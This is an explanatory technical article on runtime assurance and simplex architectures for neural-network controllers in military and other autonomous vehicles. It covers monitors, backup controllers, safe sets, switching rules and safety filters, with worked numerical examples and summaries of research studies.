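# Runtime assurance and simplex architectures as fallbacks for learned military autonomy

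## What is a runtime fallback, and why put one around a learned controller?

A runtime fallback is a simple control program that takes over from a more capable but less trusted controller when a vehicle is about to break a safety limit. It is part of a wider technique called runtime assurance, in which software checks a controller's commands while the system operates and changes or replaces those that would break a limit. When the software switches control to a verified backup, engineers call the design a simplex architecture. The less trusted controller can also be a human pilot, as in the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), where the fallback flies the aircraft away from the ground when a crash is imminent.

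Much of the current interest concerns learned controllers, meaning control software whose behaviour comes from training, usually of a neural network, rather than from rules written by a programmer. A network trained on many simulated flights may handle an aircraft better than hand-written software, but existing certification methods cannot show that it is safe. On a test aircraft, a safety pilot can override the network. A drone's operator cannot do so once an enemy jams the radio link with noise that blocks the operator's signal, so any safeguard against bad commands must already be on board.

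### The certification problem

Certification means establishing that a system conforms to the standards for its class. It depends on verification, which means showing that the system meets its requirements. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that commercial aviation requires developers to account for any failure more likely than "extremely improbable", which means one in a billion flight hours.

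Test flying alone cannot supply that evidence. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing no failure in T hours is then e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that λ is below one in a billion, a tester needs that chance to fall to 0.05, which takes about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need some 340 years. According to *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022), a safety analysis of a hypothetical neural-network flight test nicknamed Have Leash, traditional verification of autonomous control may take hundreds of billions of hours. Military authorities can accept a higher failure rate, but even a limit of one failure in a million hours would require about three million hours without a failure. Strictly, testers would have to restart the count whenever developers retrained the network.

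The alternative is to examine the software itself. Under DO-178C, the aviation standard for conventional software, developers work through fixed phases and document each one. A network's behaviour depends on numerical weights that developers set by repeated training on data, so no line of code corresponds to a requirement. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes this mismatch as a recurring obstacle. Developers have fitted learned software into the existing process only for selected jobs, such as classifying runway signs, and only up to level C. That is the middle of a scale on which level A covers software whose failure would be catastrophic. Mathematical proofs about a network are most useful when the network is small. The computation needed to run Reluplex, an early proof tool, grows exponentially with network size, and a later comparison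 of tools for air-to-air collision avoidance found none that was both complete and scalable.

Christensen and colleagues fully checked their networks for one task. The networks compress the advisory tables of a simplified collision avoidance system, so every point on a finite grid has a known correct answer. The researchers tested every point and put those the network got wrong, at most 3 per cent in the best designs, into a small lookup table that overrides the network. A network that flies air combat manoeuvres has no such set of correct answers to check against. Where exhaustive checking is possible, or where a simple controller would do the job, Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance because it adds cost, components that can fail and openings for a cyber attack.

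*A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013), written for the Air Force Research Laboratory, calls exhaustive offline testing impossible for adaptive software with a near-infinite number of states. It proposes bounding the system's behaviour while it runs and concentrating the proof on the mechanism that does the bounding. Its example is Google's self-driving car, which under California law still had to carry a driver able to intervene. To remove the driver, the study argues, developers must replace them with a certified bounding algorithm. Schierman, in *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, similarly argues that when unmanned aircraft fly without human oversight, even software that once mattered only to the mission has safety implications.

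### Five components and one command

Hobbs and colleagues divide a simplex design into five functional parts. One is the vehicle, which control engineers call the plant. The primary controller, which may be a pilot, complex software or a neural network, normally commands the vehicle. The monitor predicts whether the vehicle is about to break a safety limit. The backup controller continuously computes a safe response to the vehicle's current state. The decision logic sits between the controllers and the vehicle and chooses which controller's command to pass on. Several parts may run on one computer.

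Suppose a drone is flying beside a lead aircraft and must never come within 30 metres of it. The learned controller processes the sensor readings and issues a command, say a steep bank towards the leader. Before the command reaches the control surfaces, the monitor uses a model of the drone's motion to calculate where the bank would put it a moment later, perhaps a tenth of a second. From that point it simulates the backup manoeuvre, say a hard turn away, and checks that the drone would stay outside 30 metres all the way and finish in a condition it can hold indefinitely, such as circling in clear air. (Some monitors skip the simulation and use a region of safe states that engineers worked out beforehand.) If the check succeeds, the decision logic passes the bank through unaltered, even if it looks rash. If the check fails, the decision logic sends the backup's command instead. The cycle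 repeats with each new command.

The monitor tests whether the backup would still work after the command, which is much easier to establish than whether the command is good.

### Why the proof leaves the learned controller out

Lui Sha, the computer scientist most closely associated with the simplex architecture, illustrates the principle with a sorting problem in Sha (2008), *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A programmer has a slow sorting program that has been proved correct and a much faster one that nobody can verify. The fast program runs first, while a small verified program restricts it to rearranging the items, so that it cannot add, delete or alter any. When it finishes, one pass through the list checks the order. If the order is wrong, or a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast program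 does, and Sha notes that the proof would hold even if a human replaced the fast program.

Steering commands in flight cannot be checked in quite the same way, because a single pass over a command does not reveal whether it is correct. Sha instead proposes checking where the command would lead. The system rejects the command if it might lead to instability, and otherwise accepts it without proof that it is correct.

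The safety argument then proceeds one step at a time. Suppose the backup can save the drone from where it is now. The monitor lets a command through only if the backup could still save the drone from where that command leads. If the monitor rejects the command, the backup acts at once, from a position where it is known to work. Either way, the drone ends the step somewhere the backup can save it, so the same reasoning applies to every later step. The learned controller only supplies commands, and the proof would hold even if those commands were random. The proof instead assumes that the vehicle moves as the model predicts, that the monitor and decision logic calculate correctly and in time, and that the backup carries out its manoeuvre.

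Developers can update a learned controller without repeating the whole proof. Verification gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, and changing that controller leaves the earlier work on the assurance mechanism intact. For software that developers retrain every few weeks, this may matter more than any single safety result.

This independence requires isolating the monitor from the network. A faulty network that shares a computer with the monitor might overwrite the monitor's memory or use up its processing time, and the proof then fails for reasons unrelated to flight. Sha therefore requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, and that the simple component always runs on time. An early design by Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and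 Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, used separate memory spaces and, as one option, gave the safety software a higher processor priority. They demonstrated it on a personal computer balancing an inverted pendulum, and invited audience members to insert arbitrary bugs into the control software while it ran. The changes could improve the control but could not degrade it. However, a pendulum on a bench is very well understood, and a drone in combat meets the proof's premises far less easily.

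The proof also doesn't cover performance. A badly trained network could trigger the backup so often that the drone flies safely but never completes its mission. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the primary controller.

### Recovery or reversion

Fallbacks differ in what they do after taking over. A recovery controller intervenes in an emergency and returns control as soon as possible. Auto GCAS, the standard example, rolls the aircraft to wings level, pulls up and gives control back to the pilot. A reversionary controller finishes the task in a simpler way, with some loss of performance. The Boeing 777 has something close to this. Its normal control software was new and complex, while its secondary controller, as Sha describes it, uses control laws from the older 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. Those laws can fly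 the aeroplane, but less efficiently.

In practice the fallback controller has often been a person. Druffel (2017) notes in *A Technical History of the SEI*, about Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, that the safe mode for automated flight control means letting the pilot take over. The Air Force has kept this arrangement for its experiments with learned controllers. Castrejon, in *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, reports Kerianne Hobbs's account of two aircraft at the Test Pilot School in California, a Learjet and the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. The experimental software may fly only inside a "sandbox" smaller than the aircraft's real limits, and a human takes the controls when it strays outside.

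No operator can take over a jammed drone, so its designers must decide in advance what the software does when the learned controller makes a dangerous mistake. A recovery controller might turn the drone away from a ridge, then hand control back to the network that was flying toward it. That is reasonable if the cause was a one-off bad command. If the cause persists, because training never covered terrain like this, the network may steer for the ridge again and the drone may use up its fuel going back and forth. A reversionary controller would fly the drone home or circle, abandoning the mission. For a vehicle without a link, the choice therefore depends partly on how much of the mission a commander will give up because of a single alarm.

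### From factory upgrades to unmanned aircraft

Sha and colleagues built Simplex in the 1990s at the Software Engineering Institute for factories and defence systems whose owners were afraid to change working software, not for artificial intelligence. In one of their anecdotes, researchers had found a better process for a plant, but the line manager did not want to try it because the last attempt to modify the control code had shut production down. The usual protection, running copies on several computers and taking a majority vote, did not help. If engineers upgraded a minority of the copies, the vote cancelled the improvement, and if they upgraded a majority, a bug could bring down the whole system. Simplex let them run a new module under the supervision of a trusted one and fall back to the trusted one if the new module misbehaved.

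Danbing Seto and Bruce Krogh worked with Sha on the control theory. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the design to a vapour deposition process used in making semiconductors. In a journal article of the same year, *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, they derived the logic that picks a controller in every sampling period from the path of the physical system. Sha gave the idea its slogan in the title of a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, treats the architecture as a general method for combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Druffel's list of early prototypes includes a diving control system for the Navy and an Air Force study of advanced F-16 manoeuvres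 in Lockheed Martin's simulator, and he names the F-22 and F-35 as notable applications of the principles.

Clark and colleagues, who describe run time assurance as similar to simplex, trace the term to Barron Associates, a small research company, and Lockheed Martin around 2002. An Air Force initiative began in 2004, with Schierman leading Barron's part of the work, which soon extended beyond a single control loop. Schierman describes a framework with a monitor at each level of an unmanned fleet, from the software that keeps one aircraft steady to the software that divides the mission among all of them. Barron also worked with NASA on engines, and in *Towards Run-time Assurance of Advanced Propulsion Algorithms*, Wong, Schierman and colleagues found that certification by current practice was increasingly infeasible. Learned controllers became an explicit target later. Hobbs started a team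 at the Air Force Research Laboratory in 2020 to assure AI-based autonomy, and the standards body ASTM included a machine-learning autopilot among the worked examples in *F3269-21* (2021), its practice for unmanned aircraft.

### The unfamiliar situation

*Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, makes one of the strongest claims for this approach. It concedes that a learned component may still contain surprises, but holds that the architecture keeps them from affecting safety. The step-by-step argument supports this claim for surprises that take the form of a dangerous manoeuvre, as long as its premises hold.

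It is less clear how much a fallback helps in situations that neither the training nor the engineers foresaw. Clark and colleagues wanted runtime assurance to deal with unanticipated interactions and with battle management decisions that affect flight safety, yet they asked for a boundary covering "all possible failure modes of what is known". Someone has to define the limits in advance, choose the sensors that measure them and design a manoeuvre that respects them. A fallback restricts what a controller may do to the vehicle but does not supply the judgement that the controller lacks, so a drone that keeps its distance from the ground and from its leader can still fly towards the wrong target.

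## When does the monitor switch to the backup?

The monitor switches to the backup when the primary controller's next command would take the vehicle to a state from which the backup could no longer keep it within its limits. The switch therefore happens before the vehicle breaks any limit, and often well before.

Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a vehicle driving straight at a wall. Its state consists of its position x₁, in metres, and its speed x₂, in metres per second. The wall is at x₁ = 0, so a vehicle 50 m short of it is at −50. Speed is positive when the vehicle moves towards the wall. The controller chooses an acceleration u between −1 m/s² (full braking) and 1 m/s² (full acceleration).

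### Why an unbroken limit is too weak a test

The vehicle's one safety limit is that it must not pass the wall. Engineers write a limit as a quantity that must never fall below zero, here −x₁. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no limit. For the wall, that means every state with x₁ at or below 0, whatever the speed. For a drone flying beside a leader, it means every state in which the two aircraft are at least 30 m apart.

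A monitor that checks only whether the vehicle is still in the constraint set can switch to the backup too late. A vehicle 50 m from the wall and moving toward it at 30 m/s passes this check, but it needs 450 m to stop. Even if the backup brakes fully from this moment, the vehicle hits the wall at about 28 m/s.

Forecasting further ahead does not fix the test if the monitor forecasts the primary controller's actions instead of the backup's. Suppose the monitor predicts the primary's actions over the next three seconds and switches only if the vehicle would hit the wall in that time. At 50 m and 9.95 m/s, with the primary commanding full acceleration, the forecast ends with the vehicle 15.65 m from the wall, so the monitor does not switch. At the end of those three seconds, the vehicle is travelling at 12.95 m/s and needs 84 m to stop.

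Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, use a three-state system to prove that looking a fixed number of steps ahead does not guarantee safety. From the starting state, the primary controller can move the system into a second state, which breaks no rule. From there, both controllers lead to the third state, which is unsafe. A monitor that looks one step ahead allows the first move, which makes the violation unavoidable. Looking further ahead does not help in general, because one can always put more states that break no rule between the first move and the violation. They call this kind of lookahead popular and cite studies that rely on it.

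### The safe set

The monitor needs to know whether the backup can still stop the vehicle. Braking at 1 m/s² from a speed of x₂ takes x₂ seconds and covers x₂²/2 metres. The distance left is −x₁. The vehicle can therefore stop in time if −x₁ is at least x₂²/2, and doubling both sides gives the test that Hobbs and colleagues use:

h = −2x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0, for speeds above zero.

When the vehicle is moving toward the wall, h is twice the distance by which it would stop short under full braking. At 50 m from the wall, the highest safe speed is 10 m/s. When the vehicle is standing still or backing away, h is −x₁. Without this second case, h would be −7 for a vehicle one metre from the wall and reversing at 3 m/s, even though it is moving away.

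The safe set consists of the states where h is at least zero. It is useful because it is forward invariant under full braking, which means that a vehicle starting inside the set stays inside it. The rate of change of h is −2x₂(1 + u), which is zero when u is −1, so the distance left and the distance needed to stop shrink by the same amount. Any gentler command makes h fall.

Forward invariance depends on both the vehicle and its controller, so a different backup gives a different safe set. If the backup could brake only at half strength, stopping would take x₂² metres, and the highest safe speed 50 m from the wall would drop from 10 m/s to about 7.1 m/s. The monitor would therefore have to switch much earlier.

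The largest achievable safe set, called the viability kernel, contains every state from which some permitted sequence of commands would keep the vehicle within its limits forever. When a vehicle is heading for a wall, no command works better than full braking, so the safe set of a full-braking backup is the same as the viability kernel. In any state outside that set but still short of the wall, a collision is inevitable. An aircraft's backup is usually one fixed manoeuvre, such as a climbing turn, and its safe set is smaller than the viability kernel. The monitor will therefore sometimes switch to the backup when a better manoeuvre would still have worked later.

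### Checking a command against a region

If engineers can work out the safe set before the vehicle moves, the monitor only has to look up whether a state lies inside it. Hobbs and colleagues call this a region-based simplex filter. It repeats four steps:

1. Read the vehicle's current state and the command that the primary controller wants.
2. Use the model to calculate the state that this command would produce one time step later.
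3. If that state lies in the safe set, send the command to the vehicle.
4. If it does not, send the backup's command instead.

Take the vehicle at 50 m and 9.95 m/s, where h is 100 − 99.0025 = 0.9975. The state is safe, with about half a metre to spare. The monitor checks a command by asking what would happen if the vehicle held it for 0.1 seconds:

| Command | Position after 0.1 s | Speed after 0.1 s | h | Decision |
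|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full acceleration (1) | −49.00 m | 10.05 m/s | −3.00 | Refuse |
| Coast (0) | −49.005 m | 9.95 m/s | −0.99 | Refuse |
| Half braking (−0.5) | −49.0075 m | 9.90 m/s | 0.005 | Accept |
| Full braking (−1) | −49.01 m | 9.85 m/s | 0.9975 | Accept |

The monitor rejects full acceleration because the vehicle would then need 50.5 m to stop with only 49 m left. It also rejects coasting, which looks harmless on its own. In either case the decision logic commands full braking, and if the backup keeps control the vehicle stops about 0.5 m short. Half braking would also have been safe for this one step, but a simplex design can't choose it unless the primary controller commands it. A filter that corrects commands can choose it, and the next section covers such filters.

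Forward invariance guarantees that the backup's steps also end inside the safe set, so the earlier step-by-step argument applies here. The argument holds only if the vehicle starts in the safe set, so it does not cover a vehicle that is already moving too fast.

Designers often make the monitor use a slightly smaller region, leaving a buffer at the edge. Because h is twice the stopping margin, requiring h ≥ 2 keeps the vehicle at least a metre from the wall. Hobbs and colleagues recommend choosing a backup that returns the vehicle to the smaller region if something pushes it into the buffer.

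(Anyone implementing the method should work from the algorithms. The preprint by Hobbs and colleagues also gives two activation conditions for a related example, a mass on a spring, and the inequalities there appear to be the wrong way round. As printed, they would engage the backup deep inside the safe set and leave it off near the edge.)

### Simulating the backup on board

For most vehicles, nobody can write down h. The monitor can still test individual states by simulating the backup from each one. The simulation can stop when the vehicle reaches the backup set, a small region inside the constraint set that the vehicle never leaves once it arrives under the backup's control. For example, a car can stop, a helicopter can land, and a fixed-wing aircraft can circle in clear air. In the wall example, the backup set contains every state in which the vehicle has not hit the wall and is either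 standing still or backing away.

The simulation-based simplex filter starts from the same inputs and replaces the lookup with a forecast:

1. Calculate the state that the desired command would produce one time step later.
2. From that state, simulate the backup controller for a fixed number of steps.
3. Check that every simulated point lies in the constraint set and that the last one lies in the backup set.
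4. If both checks succeed, send the desired command. Otherwise send the backup's command.

For the full-acceleration command at 50 m, the simulation starts at −49 m and 10.05 m/s. Under full braking, the simulated vehicle reaches the wall after about 8.3 seconds, still moving at 1.7 m/s, so the monitor refuses the command. This path is a forecast of what would have happened if the monitor had accepted the command, which is why the simulated backup paths that Hobbs and colleagues plot can run through the wall while the vehicle itself stays clear of it.

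This filter works because the states that pass the test form a forward invariant set. If a state passes and the backup takes one step, the vehicle moves to the second point of the path the monitor just checked. The rest of that path is still clear and still ends in the backup set, where one more step under the backup stays safe, so the new state also passes. The monitor can therefore use this safe set without computing its boundary.

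The final check, on the backup set, is easy to leave out, but it keeps the vehicle safe after the simulation ends. Suppose the simulation covers only five seconds. A vehicle 50 m out at 9.95 m/s would still be moving when the simulation ended, so the monitor would refuse the command even though the vehicle could stop in time. The monitor would be too cautious, never letting the vehicle exceed about 5 m/s. Without the final check, it would accept any state from which five seconds of braking did not reach the wall, including many from which the vehicle would hit the wall in the sixth second.

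*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes the same switching principle for neural-network spacecraft controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical score.

### What each method costs

Calculating a safe region before flight takes far more computation than looking it up in flight. One family of methods calculates the region on a grid of states. With 100 values for each variable, the wall problem needs 10,000 grid points. The formation problem that Hobbs and colleagues describe, with two aircraft at the same altitude, has eight variables and would need 10¹⁶.

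Engineers can avoid the grid by looking for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that acts like energy and always falls while the backup is in control. A vehicle inside one of its contours stays inside, so the contour encloses a safe region. This method is cautious, because the region can leave out safe states, and the monitor will interrupt the primary controller unnecessarily in those states. In the mass-on-a-spring example, Hobbs and colleagues limit position and velocity to between −1 and 1, which makes the constraint set a square. The ellipse they find inside it covers about 69 per cent of the square, and they note that a larger safe set exists.

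A switch that relies on simulation does more of its computation on board. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) measured the difference on a simulated 12 kg spacecraft approaching another, with a speed limit that tightened as the two drew closer. The thrusters were provably always strong enough to respect the limit, so the constraint set and the safe set coincided and a simple formula described both. For the simulation-based version, the backup steered towards elliptical paths around the other spacecraft, which a satellite can follow indefinitely without fuel. Averaged over 100 runs, the simulation-based switch took 11.31 times as long to compute as the region-based one, although it looked only five seconds ahead. The ratio is specific to this problem. The two versions also used different backups, and a longer forecast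 would take longer to compute.

The simulation's accuracy also depends on its model. Errors grow as the forecast gets longer, so the backup's predicted position is less reliable ten seconds ahead than one second ahead. But simulation adapts easily. If the aircraft drops a load or a new obstacle appears, the software updates the model or the map, whereas engineers would have to recompute a stored region.

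Designers can combine a backup set calculated offline with a forecast run on board. If engineers have already shown that a vehicle is safe at 5 m/s or less with h at or above zero, those states can serve as the backup set, and a simulation that starts at 10.05 m/s needs to cover only the first five seconds of braking instead of ten. Hobbs and colleagues describe a trade-off between a larger backup set and a longer forecast, and say that complex vehicles force designers towards the forecast. In their simulations of the wall problem, the two filters' results look almost identical.

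### Handing control back

Once the backup has control, the decision logic needs a rule for returning control to the primary controller. An unlatched switch returns it as soon as the monitor would accept the primary controller's command. A latched switch keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time, a particular position or an operator's approval. Latching requires the software to keep a record that the backup is active. For a drone with no radio link, the on-board software must be able to measure the release condition.

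Unlatched switching can produce chatter, in which control flips rapidly between the two controllers. In the wall example, suppose the vehicle starts at rest 1.75 m from the wall, with a primary controller that always commands full acceleration and a monitor that decides ten times a second. The backup takes over after 1.3 seconds, 0.905 m from the wall, and brakes. When the speed has fallen to 0.2 m/s, 8 cm from the wall, the monitor allows a single step of acceleration, and the backup then has to brake again. The vehicle ends up moving back and forth within a couple of centimetres of the wall while control switches between the controllers several times a second.

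In the model, chatter is safe because the vehicle never leaves the safe set, however often control changes. Staying with the backup for longer would be just as safe. On real hardware, chatter wears out actuators and can interrupt other equipment, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, and passengers would feel each change. Dunlap and colleagues saw chatter with their simulation-based switch. Their region-based switch held the spacecraft at its speed limit, helped by a backup that calculated the exact thrust needed to stay there.

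Dunlap and colleagues propose graded responses. Plan A is the primary controller. Plan B is an unlatched filter that intervenes briefly and often. If that is not enough, or if an operator wants to investigate odd behaviour, Plan C switches to the backup and latches. Plan D is a last resort to prevent total loss, such as a spacecraft turning its solar panels to the Sun and its antenna to the Earth and waiting.

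A monitor can also switch to the backup permanently, the opposite extreme from an unlatched switch. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a switching rule trained in a detailed flight simulator. The rule consistently outperformed one written by engineers, but the recovery controller it switched to ended the flight, and the paper leaves returning control to future work.

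Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, add a minimum time under the backup, called the dwell time. Their delivery robot has to stay within 1 m of its planned path along a pavement 2 m wide. A controller trained by reinforcement learning drives the robot, with a conventional path-following controller as the backup. The learned controller regains control only if its next predicted state is safe and the dwell time has passed. The dwell time limits rapid switching, which can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable on its own. A fixed time is simple to check, but it can keep the backup in control long after the robot has recovered.

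### Switching later than the safe set allows

A monitor that doesn't rely on the primary controller can switch no later than the edge of the backup's safe set. Miller and colleagues ask whether a monitor can switch later, and they find the safe-set rule safe but not optimal. Their second example has the same three states as the first, except that the primary controller, left alone, moves from the second state back to the start. The backup would still fail from the second state, so the safe set contains only the starting state. A monitor that follows the safe-set rule therefore never lets the primary controller act, even though the primary could have run for ever without harm.

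The extra freedom depends on knowing what the primary controller will do when the backup can't help. If the primary does something else in that state, the system fails. The safety argument therefore depends on the primary controller, so developers who retrain it must repeat the safety case for the switch.

Miller and colleagues use reinforcement learning to look for the best switching rule. They train a neural network to decide at each step which controller should act. The network earns one point for every step in which the primary controller has control and receives a large penalty for breaking a safety limit. Each step counts 0.995 times as much as the one before, so no run, however long, can earn more than 200 points. Their proof requires the penalty to outweigh that total even if the violation comes at the last step, when it counts least. For a run of 400 steps, this means a penalty of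 nearly 1,500 points. With a penalty that large, the highest-scoring rule is safe if any safe rule exists.

The proof covers only the highest-scoring rule, not the network that training produces. Miller and colleagues trained for 20 rounds, tested the network after each one, and kept the best performer among the versions that were safe in testing. In one scenario, they found no safe version until they doubled the number of units per layer. The evidence that a particular network is safe therefore comes from simulation.

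They tested the method on five simulated tasks in which a vehicle follows a leader without hitting it. The baseline for comparison calculated every state the primary controller might reach within a set time and switched if any of them was unsafe. Over 100 runs with randomised parameters, the primary controller had control for these shares of the time:

| Task | Learned switch | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
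| Cruise control behind a car | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Following on a flat plane | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| Following on a flat plane with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Following an aircraft near the ground and buildings | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four followers in formation | 46.8% | 53.8% |

Neither method broke a safety limit in these runs. After a hundred runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent per run, at 95 per cent confidence. In two tasks the baseline kept the primary controller in use for longer. Miller and colleagues attribute this to training that found a safe rule but not the best one.

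The percentages are weaker evidence about the safe-set rule than they appear. In four of the five tasks the baseline used the weaker lookahead test, because the set of states from which the backup could recover was hard to calculate. Only the cruise-control baseline used that set, and there the learned switch more than tripled the primary controller's share. Part of this gain may come from the backup, which steered towards a point behind the leader in proportion to its error instead of simply braking hard. This probably made its safe set small. A stronger backup might have recovered some of the primary controller's lost time without any learning.

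The learned switch has a clearer advantage in decision speed. For the four followers, it took about 6 milliseconds per decision, while the baseline took 876, long enough for an aircraft flying at 200 m/s to cover about 175 m.

Giving the primary controller more time also does not necessarily improve the mission. When Miller and colleagues rewarded the cruise-control switch for keeping the follower close to its assigned position, the primary controller's share of the time fell from 65.3 to 5.6 per cent, but the average distance to the leader barely changed. *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to requirements beyond safety, such as eventually reaching a goal. These requirements are harder to handle. For example, if a drone earns points for staying on station but must eventually return home, no rule is best because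 the drone can always score more by waiting a little longer.

### Regions that change with the road ahead

The monitor can also switch later, without trusting the primary controller, if its safe set is less cautious. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, return to the delivery robot. A backup that can recover on a gentle bend might fail on a sharp one, so a single safe region for all bends has to allow for the worst case. They instead calculated a separate region for each range of curvature. As the robot drives, the monitor estimates which curvatures the robot would meet during a recovery and requires the robot's predicted state to lie in all the matching regions. This is less restrictive than requiring it to lie in every region.

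One design gives the monitor two backups, a slow one that can recover from more states and a faster one that gets the robot back on its path sooner. The monitor accepts a command if either backup could recover from the resulting state. Control returns when the robot enters an inner region where the backup is known to be stable, rather than after a fixed dwell time. Designers can shrink that region to prevent chatter, though varying the shrinkage made no systematic difference in tests.

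The calculation for one backup setting took an hour and 40 minutes on a laptop, for a problem with two state variables and one changing condition. On the robot, the decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a control period of 50 milliseconds.

The method worked as the theory predicts in a simulation that used the same equations as the region calculation. The researchers reversed the primary controller's steering for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs per set-up, and the robot never strayed beyond its 1 m limit, although the monitor looked only one control period ahead. Having both backups available let the primary controller drift slightly farther from the path before the monitor switched to a backup, 0.44 m on average compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m with each backup alone.

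The one-period rule failed badly on the physical robot, which strayed between 5.4 and 11.4 m from a circular path under the same kind of steering fault. Jäger and colleagues made the monitor stricter by assuming that the primary controller's command would continue for longer before the backup took over. At 10 periods, or half a second, each backup stayed within the limit on its own, but the two together slightly exceeded it on two of the three circles, reaching 1.04 and 1.11 m. This happened when the system changed directly to the faster backup during a recovery. Every set-up stayed safe only at 15 periods, with a largest deviation of 0.68 m.

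The designers therefore had to make the monitor switch earlier than their equations required, and they set this margin by experiment. The equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. The designers suggest including these effects in the offline calculation, so that a proof could set the margin.

In the last test, the primary controller was a neural network trained to imitate a human driving the robot, and the monitor used a 12-period lookahead on an urban track. Excluding false alarms at the start and end of the route, the backup took over once in each of three runs, for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of its path.

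## Can the monitor correct a command instead of replacing it?

A monitor can correct a command by acting as a safety filter. Like a simplex design, the filter passes safe commands through, but it changes an unsafe command only as much as safety requires. If a pilot banks too steeply towards a limit, the filter makes the bank shallower instead of starting a pre-planned escape manoeuvre. The best-known method, active set invariance filtering, adjusts commands continuously so that the vehicle never leaves the safe set.

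### The closest permitted command

In every control cycle the filter solves a small optimisation problem. Among all the commands the vehicle can carry out, it finds the one closest to the desired command that also satisfies a barrier condition:

minimise (u − u_des)², subject to the barrier condition,

where u_des is the primary controller's command. If that command already satisfies the condition, nothing is closer to it than itself, so it goes through unaltered.

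The barrier condition limits how fast the vehicle may approach the edge of the safe set. In the wall example, h measures the spare stopping distance, and the edge is where h is zero. In theory it's enough to require that h never falls at the edge itself, a result known as Nagumo's condition. In practice the edge has no thickness, and a vehicle that the computer checks ten times a second would jump across it between checks. Engineers therefore apply the rule throughout the safe set, but relax it further from the edge. A simple version lets h fall no faster, per second, than its own value:

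rate of change of h ≥ −h.

The rule lets h fall by up to 19 per second when it is 19, but by only 1 per second when it is 1. h therefore shrinks at most exponentially, so a value of 19 is still at least about 7 a second later and never reaches zero.

While the vehicle is moving towards the wall, h changes at the rate −2x₂(1 + u), so the condition becomes a cap on acceleration:

u ≤ h/(2x₂) − 1.

At 50 m and 9 m/s, h is 19 and the cap is 19/18 − 1, or about 0.06. If the primary controller commands an acceleration of 1, the filter sends 0.06. If it commands zero acceleration, the filter passes the command unchanged. A switching monitor would have allowed the full acceleration, because h would still be 15.4 a tenth of a second later.

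Hobbs and colleagues give two requirements for this to guarantee safety. Obeying the condition must keep the vehicle in the safe set, and from every state in that set at least one available command must satisfy the condition. In the wall example, full braking always satisfies the condition because it holds h constant. The second requirement is harder to meet on a real vehicle, and h must be chosen carefully. A designer can't use the distance to the wall as h, because its rate of change depends on speed and not acceleration, so the condition would place no limit on the command.

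Most vehicles have several commands and several limits. An aircraft's filter might adjust both the roll rate and the pull on the stick. If the vehicle's motion depends linearly on its commands, each limit rules out all the commands on one side of a straight line, and the filter picks the remaining command closest to the original. This is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve.

### Earlier and gentler, or later and abrupt

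Suppose the primary controller keeps demanding full acceleration from 50 m and 9 m/s, and both designs update ten times a second. The results differ within the first second:

| Time | Speed with switch | Command with switch | Speed with filter | Command with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 9.00 m/s | 1 | 9.00 m/s | 0.06 |
| 0.2 s | 9.20 m/s | 1 | 9.00 m/s | −0.15 |
| 0.4 s | 9.40 m/s | 1 | 8.96 m/s | −0.30 |
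| 0.5 s | 9.50 m/s | −1 | 8.93 m/s | −0.37 |
| 1.0 s | 9.00 m/s | −1 | 8.69 m/s | −0.62 |

The switch leaves the primary controller alone for half a second, then goes from full acceleration to full braking in a single step. The filter intervenes at once and applies the brakes gradually. However, it also intervenes when danger is further off. At 50 m, it reduces a full-acceleration command at any speed above about 8.2 m/s, whereas the switch does not intervene until about 9.8 m/s.

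Designers can adjust this trade-off by changing how fast h may fall. If h may fall at ten times its own value per second, the filter also starts trimming at about 9.8 m/s. At 9.95 m/s it applies roughly half braking, which is also the gentlest command the switching monitor would accept there. If h may fall at only a tenth of its value per second, trimming starts at 2.4 m/s, and the filter would rarely pass the primary controller's commands unchanged. The rate also has an upper limit, because if h could fall by more than its whole value in the tenth of a second between updates, the vehicle could cross the edge before the filter ran again.

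Hobbs and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulations of the wall problem and found the filters slightly more cautious, because of this margin. The filters' output also varies smoothly, which avoids the chatter an unlatched switch can produce.

A filter can also allow states that a weak backup would rule out. The half-strength braking backup limited a simplex design to about 7.1 m/s at 50 m, but a filter that considers every available command, including full braking, can allow up to 10 m/s. If engineers can write down h beforehand, the filter needs no backup controller. Hobbs and colleagues still recommend one, because a disturbance might push the vehicle outside the safe set, where there may be no permitted command.

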